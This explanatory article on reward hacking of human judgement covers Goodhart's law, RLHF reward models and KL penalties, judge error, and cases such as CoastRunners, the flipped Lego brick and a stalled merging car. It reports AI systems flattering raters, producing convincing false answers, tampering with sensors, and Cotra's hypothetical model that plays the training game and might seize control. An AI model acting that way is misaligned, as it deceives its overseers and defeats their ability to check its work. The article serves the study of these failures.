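# Reward hacking of human judgement: when winning approval is easier than doing the task

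## Rewards, proxies and human judges

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores highly on the measure its developers train it on without doing the task they intended. Researchers call the measure a proxy because it stands in for a task that nobody can measure directly. For example, points in a game stand in for racing well, and passed tests stand in for working code. For writing, advice and most other work done in language, the usual proxy is the score a person gives after reading the output. That person is the system's judge, though a program or a second AI model can also fill the role.

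A system trained on human judgements of its work can get a high score either by doing the work well or by producing work that only looks good to the judge. When the judge cannot tell the difference, training rewards both equally.

### Goodhart's law

Economists encountered this problem well before machine learning researchers did. In the early 1970s, central banks, including Britain's, began using targets for the money supply to guide policy. Each country tended to choose the monetary measure that had had the most stable relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 might explain some of this, but the breakdowns were worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

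Charles Goodhart wrote in *Problems of monetary management* (1975), a Reserve Bank of Australia conference paper, that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". In a later account, reposted online as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he called this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

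In one everyday example, a government target required emergency departments in English hospitals to see patients within four hours. ISRF's *Target Culture and How To Defeat It* describes Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood's findings on how hospitals responded. Some kept patients in queues of ambulances until managers could be sure of seeing them in time, and some put trolleys in hallways and relabelled them as beds. Some brought in extra staff and cancelled operations elsewhere for as long as the measurement lasted. The extra staff presumably did get people treated sooner for a while. But the relabelled trolleys changed only the figure, and the patients held in ambulances were still waiting, even though that time wasn't counted.

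### How a model learns from approval

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, which means a rule for choosing outputs. The policy produces outputs, each output receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that outputs with high rewards become more probable. The reward is the only information the algorithm has about quality. When an answer earns a high reward, training makes similar answers more likely, whether the answer earned that reward by being right or by sounding right.

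Nobody can write a formula for a good summary, but most people can say which of two summaries they prefer, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases the reward on people's preferences. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attribute the method's appeal to good behaviour being easier to recognise than to demonstrate or to specify in a handwritten reward. RLHF depends on that assumption, which weakens as the work gets harder to check.

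Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits the standard recipe to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model. Developers first teach a raw language model to answer questions by training it on good examples. They then draw two answers to the same prompt from this model (also described in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025), and a person says which is better. They repeat this with many prompts and many people to build a dataset of comparisons.

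From these comparisons they train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model adapted to put out a single number instead of text. Training pushes the number for the preferred answer above the number for the rejected one. In the most common version, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the difference between two scores fixes the predicted chance that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

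P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. If they are equal, the formula predicts that people will pick A half the time. If A's score is two points higher, it predicts that they will pick A about 88 per cent of the time. The formula has no term for whether A was correct, because the reward model is trained on people's choices and learns to predict them.

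In the last step, the policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards what scored well. The practical reason for using a reward model is that no person has to read these answers, so far more text can be scored than any group of raters could manage.

Unchecked, this last step tends to go wrong. Among the results Lambert lists are repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that a reader can follow to a wildly wrong answer. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

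training reward = r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is the answer and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when the two are identical. Developers estimate it by sampling answers from the policy and averaging the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the policy gives each answer and the probability the starting model gave it. If an answer has become a hundred times more probable than it was at the start, its penalty is β times log 100, or about 4.6β. Roughly speaking, the answer's reward has to be higher by that amount to offset the penalty.

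According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used this penalty in 2026. It keeps the policy's answers close to the kind that people compared, where the reward model's predictions are most trustworthy. But it limits only how far the policy moves, regardless of whether its answers become better or more persuasive.

RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Lambert and his co-workers named in 2024. This method replaces the reward model with an automatic check on the answer, but the check can also be a poor proxy for the task.

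### Two places where the score can go wrong

Two separate gaps lie between the number that RLHF maximises and the real quality of the work. Write R for the reward model's score, H for the judgement the human would have given, and Q for real quality, all on one scale. Then

R − Q = (R − H) + (H − Q)

The first bracket is reward-model error and the second is judge error.

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published a demonstration of reward-model error, which Lambert reproduces. They split a set of human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of the two. At around 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. Both reward models had learned from the same kind of human choices, so exploiting a weakness common to the judges should have raised both scores. The policy had instead begun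 to exploit mostly the quirks of one reward model.

Human judges make errors even when no reward model is involved. In a 2022 study that Casper and colleagues cite, Saunders and colleagues had people look for mistakes in summaries by a model trained to summarise passages. The readers had unlimited time but missed more than half of the critical errors. A reward model that predicted these readers' verdicts perfectly would give high scores to summaries with serious errors, as long as the errors were of the kind that readers overlook.

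Training the reward model on more comparisons helps with the first problem, because R can then come closer to H. But as training changes the policy's answers, they stop resembling the ones people compared at the start, so developers collect more comparisons on the new answers. Lambert doubts that the gap between R and H ever closes. He considers some overoptimisation, meaning training on a proxy past the point where real quality starts to fall, unavoidable when the reward is a learned model.

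More labels do much less to reduce judge error. Some of this error comes from hurried or bored judges, whose random mistakes largely cancel out over enough labels. Casper and colleagues class such mistakes as tractable, but they also point out that mistakes can be correlated across raters. Correlated mistakes do not cancel out. If most judges overrate the same sort of answer, ten times as many labels will teach the reward model to overrate it with greater confidence. R converges on H, but H − Q does not change.

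Casper and colleagues classify two failings of human judges as fundamental limits that no improvement within RLHF could fully remove. People cannot evaluate performance on difficult tasks well, and they can be misled. A model can therefore learn to produce misleading output without any malice, because training reinforces whatever tricks reliably win approval.

Reward-model error is also easier to find than judge error. A developer can catch it by comparing the reward model's scores with fresh human judgements. This comparison doesn't reveal judge error, because the fresh judgements contain it too. Finding judge error takes a better judge, such as an expert or a reader with the answer key, and there may not be one for the tasks where people most want help from an AI system.

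### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's remark does not explain how pressure on a measure destroys its value. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, all of which occur in essay marking.

In regressional Goodhart, the measure is the goal plus some noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise them. The highest-marked of five hundred essays is probably good, but it probably also had a generous marker, so its quality is likely to be somewhat below its mark.

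Extremal Goodhart happens when selecting strongly for a high score on a measure leads to cases unlike any in which the measure and the goal were correlated. Among ordinary essays, those with richer vocabularies tend to be better written, but the essay with the richest vocabulary of all may be unreadable.

In causal Goodhart, someone acts on the measure, or on something that usually accompanies quality, and doing so breaks its link to quality. For example, long essays often score well because informed students have more to say. If a teacher therefore requires two extra pages, students pad their essays.

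In adversarial Goodhart, a second party with its own aims knows the measure and manipulates it. For example, a student who notices that the marker never looks up references can invent them.

A forum reply, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, argues that regressional Goodhart is not Goodhart's law at all, and that the list underplays cases which arise between a principal and an agent acting on the principal's behalf. The first objection has some merit, because the top-marked essay is still the best bet in the pile even if the mark overstates its quality, so the mark is still a good measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats regressional Goodhart as the easiest kind to beat, since anyone who knows how noisy the marks are can discount them by Bayes' rule.

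How mild the effect is depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses this same model of a goal plus an error. With normally distributed errors, the effect is very weak. If the errors follow a power law and have a thicker tail than the goal, the relationship reverses among the highest-scoring cases, where a better score goes with worse real quality. For example, a marker who is usually off by a point or two will still put good essays first, but one who is nearly always right and occasionally greatly overrates a bad essay will put that essay first. Fluent text full of claims that the reader cannot check seems a plausible source of rare, very large errors, though the theorem does not settle that.

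The other three kinds map onto RLHF fairly directly. The KL penalty is mainly a defence against extremal Goodhart, which *Embedded Agency* compares to extrapolation. Typical outputs are safe, but problems start, often abruptly, when optimisation moves the policy away from them. For causal Goodhart, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model that has learned to treat length as a sign of quality, because informative answers tend to be long. A policy trained against it will write longer answers that are no better.

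Adversarial Goodhart is the hardest to place. Manheim and Garrabrant include in it the case where a regulator rewards an agent according to the measure. They call this a cobra effect, after a possibly apocryphal bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed the snakes. RLHF has the same structure, with the policy as the agent and the reward as the bounty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says its experiments were not expected to capture any adversarial effect, because the models of the time were not powerful enough to manipulate the proxy actively, and warns that its results might not hold for models that were. A weak policy can still arrive at the student's invented references by luck, and reinforcement will keep them. One reason to expect the danger to grow with ability is that a more capable policy can work out what the marker fails to check, without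 relying on luck.

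## Why a more capable system gains more from influencing its judge

A student who invents a reference gains nothing if the marker looks it up. The argument that AI systems will win approval without doing the work, and will do so more as they improve, depends in the same way on what judges fail to notice. Its best-known versions come from essays written between 2019 and 2022, whose authors were reasoning about systems more capable than any that existed at the time. It has roughly five premises:

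1. Training rewards a policy for its judge's approval, and a judge can respond only to what they notice.
2. On some tasks judges make systematic mistakes, so some outputs win more approval than better work would.
3. The policy sometimes produces such outputs during training.
4. Training makes whatever scores well more common.
5. As a policy becomes more capable than its judge, more of the quality of its work lies beyond what the judge can see, and its ability to make work look good improves at least as fast as its ability to do the work.

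Premises 1 and 2 imply only that approval can rise without quality improving. We also need premises 3 and 4 to conclude that training will lead systems to raise approval this way, and premise 5 to conclude that the problem grows with ability. Someone could accept that current systems flatter their raters and still expect better systems to do it less.

Premises 1 and 4 describe how RLHF works. There is evidence for premise 2, such as the errors readers overlooked in model-written summaries. Premises 3 and 5 are less certain.

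### Ten units of effort

Suppose a policy has 10 units of effort to spend on a piece of work. Each unit adds either one point of real quality or half a point of appearance, such as a confident tone or an impressive list of sources. The judge can distinguish quality only up to 6 points, so work with 7 points of quality looks the same as work with 10. Points of appearance always add to the score.

If the policy puts all 10 units into quality, the work reaches quality 10 and the judge gives it a score of 6. The highest-scoring mix puts 6 units into quality and 4 into appearance, for a score of 8 and a quality of 6. A unit of appearance adds only half as much to the score as a unit of quality does below level 6, but past that level more quality doesn't raise the score at all.

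Suppose the task is harder, and each point of quality takes 3 units. Spending all 10 units on honest work gives a quality and a score of 3.3, while spending them all on appearance gives a score of 5 with a quality of zero. The judge could have seen any improvement in quality here, but a unit of real work adds only a third of a point to the score, and a unit of appearance still adds half a point.

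Appearance can therefore pay because the judge has reached their limit or because the task is too hard for the policy. More ability has different effects in these two situations:

| Situation | Highest-scoring use of effort | Score | Quality | Honest work: score | Honest work: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units, quality costs 1 unit a point | 6 on quality, 4 on appearance | 8 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
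| 20 units, quality costs 1 unit a point | 6 on quality, 14 on appearance | 13 | 6 | 6 | 20 |
| 10 units, quality costs 3 units a point | 10 on appearance | 5 | 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 10 units, quality costs 1.5 units a point | 9 on quality, 1 on appearance | 6.5 | 6 | 6 | 6.7 |

When the judge is at their limit, doubling the policy's effort raises the advantage of the best mix over honest work from 2 points to 7. Quality stays at 6, although the policy could have reached 20.

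On the hard task, if greater ability means quality takes 1.5 units instead of 3, the highest-scoring policy switches from pure appearance to nearly all real work. But if the same improvement also doubled the points gained from appearance to one per unit, pure appearance would score highest again. So for hard tasks, premise 5 depends on whether a policy improves at presentation as fast as it improves at real work.

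The example also leaves out punishment. If the judge catches the padding one time in four and scores that work zero, the mix that scored 8 averages 6, the same as honest work. With 20 units of effort, the judge would have to catch the padding about 54 per cent of the time to make the two averages equal, so checking has to improve as the policy becomes more capable.

### What trial and error can reach

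Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) gives a reason to expect presentation to improve as systems become more capable. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It is much harder to learn by trial and error how to help Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, because there is no quick way to measure whether the help was good. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between reducing someone's feeling of uncertainty and increasing their knowledge. He argues that machine learning will widen the advantage that easily measured goals already have, because it can search through far more strategies than people can. He expects people to notice the problem and improve their proxies for a while, until the systems become too complex for people to correct by reasoning about them.

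Christiano gave a second reason in an earlier piece, which Carl Shulman quotes in the comments under Christiano's essay. A system judged through sensors can either make good things happen or control what reaches the sensors, and what reaches the sensors is much less constrained than the state of the world. Similarly, a convincing report of a successful experiment has to meet fewer requirements than the experiment itself.

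No measurement supports either reason. Much of a language model's ability comes from training on existing text and on problems with checkable answers, where pleasing a human judge brings no reward. That training also makes the real work easier. The early evidence doesn't clearly favour premise 5 either, since larger policies in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not overoptimise more than smaller ones.

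A judge can reach their limit once a system has more knowledge of the subject than they do, even if it doesn't surpass people in general. A language model trained on a lot of medical writing may already be in this position when it advises someone with no medical training. Researchers can also create the situation deliberately, in a set-up called sandwiching. They pick a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another, such as people who can't program and programmers, and look for ways to help the weaker group reach the experts' verdicts. Researchers can then find the weaker group's errors by comparing its verdicts with the experts'.

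### Selection without intent

A system can learn to mislead its judge without intending to deceive anyone. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* (2022) is a mathematical study of when proxies are safe to optimise. It uses "optimising" to mean running a search process, such as gradient descent, that produces a sequence of candidate policies.

The standard RLHF objective, reward minus β times the KL divergence, makes it possible to calculate how common such a search can make misleading answers. The policy that maximises this objective is

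π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gave to answer y, and r(y) is the answer's reward. Suppose that 1 per cent of the starting model's answers to some question are wrong in a way that impresses raters, and that these answers earn 2 points more than the rest. With β at 0.5, training multiplies their odds by e⁴, or about 55, and the best policy gives them 36 per cent of the time. With a weaker penalty, β at 0.2, it gives them more than 99 per cent of the time. The calculation involves only starting probabilities and rewards, and would come out the same for a system with no idea that it had a judge.

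This is an ideal optimum, but real training can reinforce only the answers that the model produces, which is why premise 3 matters. If the starting model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of giving a certain misleading answer, that answer will in practice never appear during training. A more capable model is more likely to produce elaborate misleading answers by chance, which training can then reinforce, but it is also more likely to produce excellent ones.

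### When the system can predict its judge

The tricks a policy learns in this way are separate habits, so developers can correct them one at a time. If they notice that raters favour long answers, they can adjust the scores for length. A policy that can predict its judge's reactions is harder to correct, because it can find a misleading answer to a new task without having been rewarded for a similar one.

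Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, study this problem with an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. The system predicts what the camera would show after each of many possible sequences of actions, then carries out the sequence whose predicted footage people would rate best. Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might let the thief replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. If the footage looks the same in both cases, people will give it the same rating.

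To predict the footage correctly after tampering, the system's predictor must somehow represent that tampering will occur. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a second component, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to know the right answers.

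Two different reporters would do well in this training. A direct translator would put what the predictor represents into human terms. A human simulator would give the answer a person would reach after seeing the footage and the actions. The two give the same answers whenever people are right. When tampering is too sophisticated for people to detect, the direct translator reports it, but the human simulator says the diamond is safe.

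If every training label were correct, the human simulator and the translator would score equally well, but labelling errors favour the simulator. When a person mistakenly labels a tampered scene as safe, the simulator reproduces the mistake and is scored as correct, while the translator is penalised for giving the right answer.

Training might still favour the direct translator if it were the simpler program. But the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of proposed solutions, considers cases in which the human simulator is much simpler and faster. Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible case in which a training method fails, so their argument shows that honest reporting isn't guaranteed but doesn't estimate how often training would go wrong.

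In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Cotra extends the argument from answering questions to behaviour in general. She imagines a company that takes only basic safety measures and trains a model called Alex with human feedback on a wide range of difficult tasks, until it can automate scientific research. Cotra expects such a model to understand how its training works and what its raters get wrong, which she calls situational awareness. She compares Alex to an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marks.

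According to Cotra, training would then push Alex towards "playing the training game", which means making its behaviour look as good as possible to its raters and knowingly going against their intentions where that earns more reward. In her example, the Catholic Church trains Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably earn more reward by hiding or softening the discovery than by announcing it.

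Honesty earns Alex as much reward as playing the training game when the raters are right, but less when they make a mistake that Alex can detect. Developers could make the rewards equal only by removing every such mistake from training.

In the *Appendices* to her essay, Cotra considers improving the raters. For example, people who know the Earth is round could grade Alex's answers to people who believe it is flat. She expects this to prevent some kinds of flattery, but Alex could still learn to satisfy the best-informed raters the company could plausibly employ. Improving the raters may help more than this suggests. In the effort example, raising the judge's limit from 6 to 8 raises the quality of the highest-scoring mix from 6 to 8, though the policy still puts its last 2 units into appearance.

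The ability to predict a judge can be used honestly, much as good teachers anticipate what their students will misunderstand. A policy can use it to explain a true answer clearly or to make a false one convincing. Which of these it learns to do depends partly on which mistakes its judge rewards.

Cotra then argues that a system like Alex would probably try to take control from humans. That conclusion needs further assumptions about how the system's behaviour would change once people had less control over it. She doesn't think white lies and flattery during training would be an existential threat by themselves, since students, employees and advertisers already do similar things.

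### The economists' version

Economists have studied the same kind of problem with employees. In a 1991 paper on jobs with several tasks, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that rewarding the tasks an employer can measure draws effort away from those that are hard to measure. If a school pays teachers by exam results, they have less reason to encourage curiosity. An employer may therefore do better with weaker incentives when an important part of the job is hard to measure.

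Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI systems. In their version, a piece of work has N dimensions of quality, such as accuracy and clarity. Spending effort eᵢ on dimension i produces quality gᵢ(eᵢ), with diminishing returns, and the system can spend at most B units of effort in total. The developer values dimension i at a rate wᵢ. The evaluation covers only K of the N dimensions and rewards each of those at a rate rᵢ. Wang and Huang assume that the system divides its effort as if it were maximising

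Σ w̃ᵢ · gᵢ(eᵢ)

where the weight w̃ᵢ is

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a dimension that the evaluation covers
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for a dimension that it does not cover.

The number λ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how far the score drives the system's behaviour, rather than the developer's priorities that the system has partly adopted. When the system divides its effort optimally for itself, an extra unit of effort brings the same weighted return on every dimension it works on. The dimensions the score doesn't cover have the lowest weights relative to their real value, so they receive less effort than the developer would want. This part of the proof holds up, but several of the paper's broader conclusions depend on its assumptions.

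The result requires the evaluation to ignore some dimensions of quality completely. Wang and Huang extend it to any evaluation that produces fewer numbers than there are dimensions, and they treat a single overall score as an extreme case of lost information. But a single score causes distortion only if it leaves out dimensions or weighs them wrongly. The developer's own objective, Σ wᵢ · qᵢ, where qᵢ is the quality on dimension i, is a single number, and a judge whose score matched it would reward every dimension at the right rate.

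Wang and Huang also propose measuring the distortion in advance with an index, Dᵢ = w̃ᵢ/wᵢ. They state that when all dimensions have the same returns to effort, a covered dimension with an index above 1 will receive too much effort. This isn't always true, because the dimensions compete for the same budget. Take three equally valuable dimensions with indices of 1.2, 3 and 0.5, a budget of 10 units of effort, and quality equal to the square root of effort. The developer would want about 3.3 units spent on each, but the system spends about 1.3, 8.4 and 0.2, so the dimension with an index of 1.2 receives too little. The index also doesn't rank dimensions by how much effort they receive, unless the developer values them all equally.

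The dimension with the highest index always receives too much effort in the basic model. This result is enough to support the paper's account of sycophancy, in which raters overvalue pleasant answers compared with accurate ones.

The paper's claim about systems that use tools is weaker. A new tool can interact with every existing one, so Wang and Huang assume that the number of dimensions of quality grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly, the share of dimensions it covers falls towards zero. They conclude that hacking becomes more severe without limit.

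In their own model, however, the loss can shrink as the evaluation covers a smaller share of the dimensions. Suppose that the developer values all dimensions equally, quality is the square root of effort, the evaluation rewards the dimensions it covers at their true value, and λ is 0.5. The developer loses 5.7 per cent of the achievable value when the evaluation covers a third of the dimensions, but only 0.5 per cent when it covers one in a hundred. With so few dimensions scored, the score diverts little effort, and the system mostly follows the developer's priorities. If λ is 1, the system responds only to the score, and the loss does approach 100 per cent as coverage falls. The bleak conclusion about tools depends on how far the system has adopted the developer's priorities.

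The main theorem also gives no reason to think that hacking gets worse with ability. If a more capable system has a larger budget B, it spends more effort on every dimension, including those that nobody scores. To conclude that hacking does get worse, Wang and Huang also assume that evaluation covers the same amount or less as systems improve and their outputs become more complex. They then conjecture that beyond some level of ability, a system will spend effort on making its work harder to evaluate. They acknowledge that the proof is incomplete. The economic model therefore supports the claim that approval and quality can differ, but it yields premise 5 only if something close to that premise is assumed.

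The competition for effort may be weaker in language models than in employees. Careful reasoning can improve both the facts a judge checks and the ones the judge doesn't, and Wang and Huang accept that such overlaps reduce the distortion. Sounding confident also takes a language model very little effort, so it needn't give up much real work to be convincing. The conflict is sharper when the judge dislikes the correct answer, because the system then can't both be accurate and win approval.

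### Whether trained systems pursue reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner disputes a common step in this reasoning, from the fact that reinforcement learning uses reward to adjust a policy to the conclusion that the policy will pursue reward. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. An agent rewarded for eating pizza, for example, would be a reward optimizer if it preferred the reward without the pizza to the pizza without the reward. Turner argues that people have been too quick to assume that training will produce such agents. Rewards strengthen the computations that led to them, and those could amount to an interest in pizza instead of reward.

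Most of the argument about judges holds despite this objection. Premises 1 to 4 are about which outputs training makes more common, and they don't depend on the policy having a particular goal. If raters reward impressive wrong answers, a policy can learn to give such answers without having any concept of reward.

The objection is a bigger problem for Cotra's account of Alex. She expects the model to understand how it earns reward and to use that understanding deliberately in new situations. A model trained on approval might instead learn a narrower habit, such as agreeing with whoever is speaking, or it might mostly learn to do the tasks. Cotra replies to similar doubts that it would be risky to assume that training powerful enough to produce Alex would still favour honesty when dishonesty consistently earns more reward. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show which motives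 training would produce.

She also describes the evidence that would change her mind. Researchers would first have to show that a model has some ability, such as recognising the colour red. They would then choose rewards that seem to favour using that ability, and correctly predict that the model will show a specific different behaviour. She would want many such predictions to succeed in different areas. This standard is demanding for optimists, who would have to know exactly how training falls short of the highest reward. It also puts the burden of proof only on them, although the claim that Alex would play the training game is itself a prediction about what training produces.

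In a note added in 2023, Turner limits his essay to model-free policy gradients, a family of training methods that includes PPO, the algorithm in the original InstructGPT recipe. The essay therefore doesn't cover systems that search directly for actions they predict a judge will approve of, such as the SmartVault, whose designers made approval the target of its search.

### Whether checking is easier than doing

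Another objection is that judges don't need to be as capable as the systems they judge, because checking work is often easier than doing it. Many people can follow a proof they could never have found. Cotra accepts that asking a system to justify its claims would probably work well in areas such as mathematics and physics, where proofs and demonstrations are unusually easy to provide and unusually decisive. She is less hopeful about policy, economics, sociology and parts of biology, where the evidence leaves more room for interpretation and a decisive study may be too expensive. Judges can also be wrong about what counts as good evidence. In her example of the medieval Church, judges might give a papal declaration more weight than an astronomer's observations.

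Even when checking work is easier than doing it properly, faking it may be easier still. Training favours real work only if the judge's checks make fakes less rewarding than the best honest attempt. In the hard version of the effort example, the judge could see all the quality the policy could produce, but pure appearance still scored higher because the judge gave it credit. If the judge had given no credit for appearance, the policy would have had no incentive to fake, even though the task was just as hard. Automatic tests can fail in a similar way, and researchers have since reported that coding agents game their tests more often on harder tasks.

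One proposal for helping judges is to break a large claim into smaller ones that people can judge reliably, and another is to have two systems debate the answer. Cotra doubted that either would be enough for broad questions, partly because an early study with human debaters found that the dishonest ones often had a winning strategy.

Christiano is more optimistic about blatant manipulation. In the comment thread, he writes that he expects people to avoid the most overt failures, such as systems tampering with sensors, for a long time, even if they don't solve the whole problem. Most ways of corrupting a sensor involve intermediate steps that leave hints, and a weaker AI system could recognise those hints and give a low reward. He thinks this defence would eventually fail, but quite late.

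Shulman doubts that such partial success would last. He expects people who have fairly trustworthy AI systems to use them to build better ones and reverse much of the damage. If people can no longer do that, he expects them to lose nearly all control over the future.

Christiano's defence works best against manipulation that takes several detectable steps. Slanting a summary may not take such steps, because the writer only has to leave out an inconvenient fact. To notice the omission, a judge has to know the fact already or check the original.

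## A boat race and other rewards written by hand

In the best-known early examples of reward hacking, programmers write a rule that awards points, and no human judges the result. An agent, a system that acts in a game or simulator, learns whatever behaviour collects the most points.

CoastRunners is a boat-racing computer game. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course, although most people would take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that the company trained on this score. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games, assuming that the score would reflect how well a player raced.

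The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. The agent still scored 20 per cent more on average than human players, and more than it could have by completing the course normally.

Clark and Amodei write that "it turned out" that the layout of the targets allowed a high score without finishing the race, but they don't describe how anyone noticed the flaw. The agent scored higher than people, so it would have seemed successful from the score alone, but anyone watching the boat would have seen that it wasn't racing.

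*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI company DeepMind, classes the points for targets as a shaping reward. Such a reward gives an agent something to learn from before it first reaches the goal. It can also change which behaviour is best, unless it is "potential-based". A potential-based reward assigns a number to every position and gives the agent the change in that number as it moves. If the number rises by 10 across the lagoon, the boat gains 10 on the way over and loses 10 on the way back. A full circle therefore earns nothing (ignoring any discount on later rewards), whereas the CoastRunners targets gave points on every lap.

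Another of their examples is a simulated robot arm meant to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, rewarded the arm in stages, with 0.125 for reaching the first brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for stacking it. The rule counted the brick as grasped if it was at least 3 cm above the table, "which is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". But in one version, the code measured the height from the wrong point on the brick. The arm flipped the brick over, which raised its underside above the threshold, and earned the grasping reward without holding anything.

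Krakovna and colleagues wrote that the arm was rewarded for the height of the brick's underside. A reader of the forum version of *Specification gaming* asked why the arm hadn't then put the upside-down brick on top of the other one, to raise the underside further. A co-author replied that the reward was a fixed amount for any height above 3 cm, so flipping the brick was the easier way to get it.

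The boat's score counted targets correctly, but hitting targets was a poor stand-in for racing. The arm's reward failed to detect the grasp it was written to detect. Among other failures, Popov and colleagues found that the arm didn't stack the brick because it would have lost the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. In their final experiment, they rewarded only a finished stack and made the task learnable by starting training attempts at points along a successful run. They report that their trained policies stacked the bricks from 95.5 per cent of 1,000 random starting positions.

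### Stronger agents, lower true reward

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested whether a better agent would exploit a flawed reward more, which these anecdotes can't show. It used four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, blood sugar control for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers defined a true reward for each task and wrote nine flawed proxies across the four tasks. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured a different quantity, and one monitored only part of the road. The researchers trained each agent on a proxy and then scored it on the true reward.

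Pan and colleagues varied ability mainly by changing the number of parameters in the agent's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000. As checks, they also varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. Larger networks earned a lower true reward on five of the nine proxies. On four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size, and the agent began to behave in a qualitatively different way. The researchers call these drops phase transitions.

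In one traffic task, cars on a slip road have to merge onto a motorway. The true reward favours short average journey times, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Small networks learned to merge while slowing the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the cars they controlled on the slip road, so motorway traffic never had to slow down.

A made-up example shows why this raises the reward. Suppose there are 19 cars on the motorway and one waiting to join. If it merges and everyone slows to 25 metres per second, the average speed is 25. If it stays put and never arrives, the others continue at 30 and the average across all 20 cars is 28.5.

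Checking that the proxy and the true reward usually rise together would often have failed to rule out these proxies, because the two were positively correlated in most of the cases where hacking occurred. The merging task was the only exception among those tested. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, on a measure where guessing gets 50.

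Some of the five declines are less clear-cut than the stranded car. In the diabetes task, larger networks better prevented dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. This counts as a failure because Pan and colleagues defined the true reward as the expected cost to a poorer patient. In the COVID task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. The true reward also included a political cost, which the proxy left out. Many people would prefer the larger networks' policies in both tasks. In one Riverraid task, where the proxy rewarded surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks generally flew better and earned more of the true reward.

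No person scored anything in these experiments. Pan and colleagues also chose the proxies themselves, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. The results do show that a flaw which is harmless with a weak agent can become harmful with a stronger one, sometimes without a gradual decline beforehand. The experiments can't show whether human judgement has flaws of this kind, but if it does, raters who were reliable on one model's work may be unreliable on its successor's. A person might be harder to exploit than a formula, since anyone watching the slip road would notice the car that never moved, but a person can also be persuaded.

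### When a proxy is safe to optimise

A developer would ideally use a proxy that no agent could exploit, however capable it was. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (also published with "gaming" in place of "hacking"), worked out when such proxies exist. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average. A proxy is hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

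J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy is hackable if the set of policies contains a pair, π and π′, such that switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is unhackable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) treats this as the canonical definition but notes that it is strict. A single pair makes a proxy hackable, however small the loss in true reward and however unlikely an agent is to find the pair.

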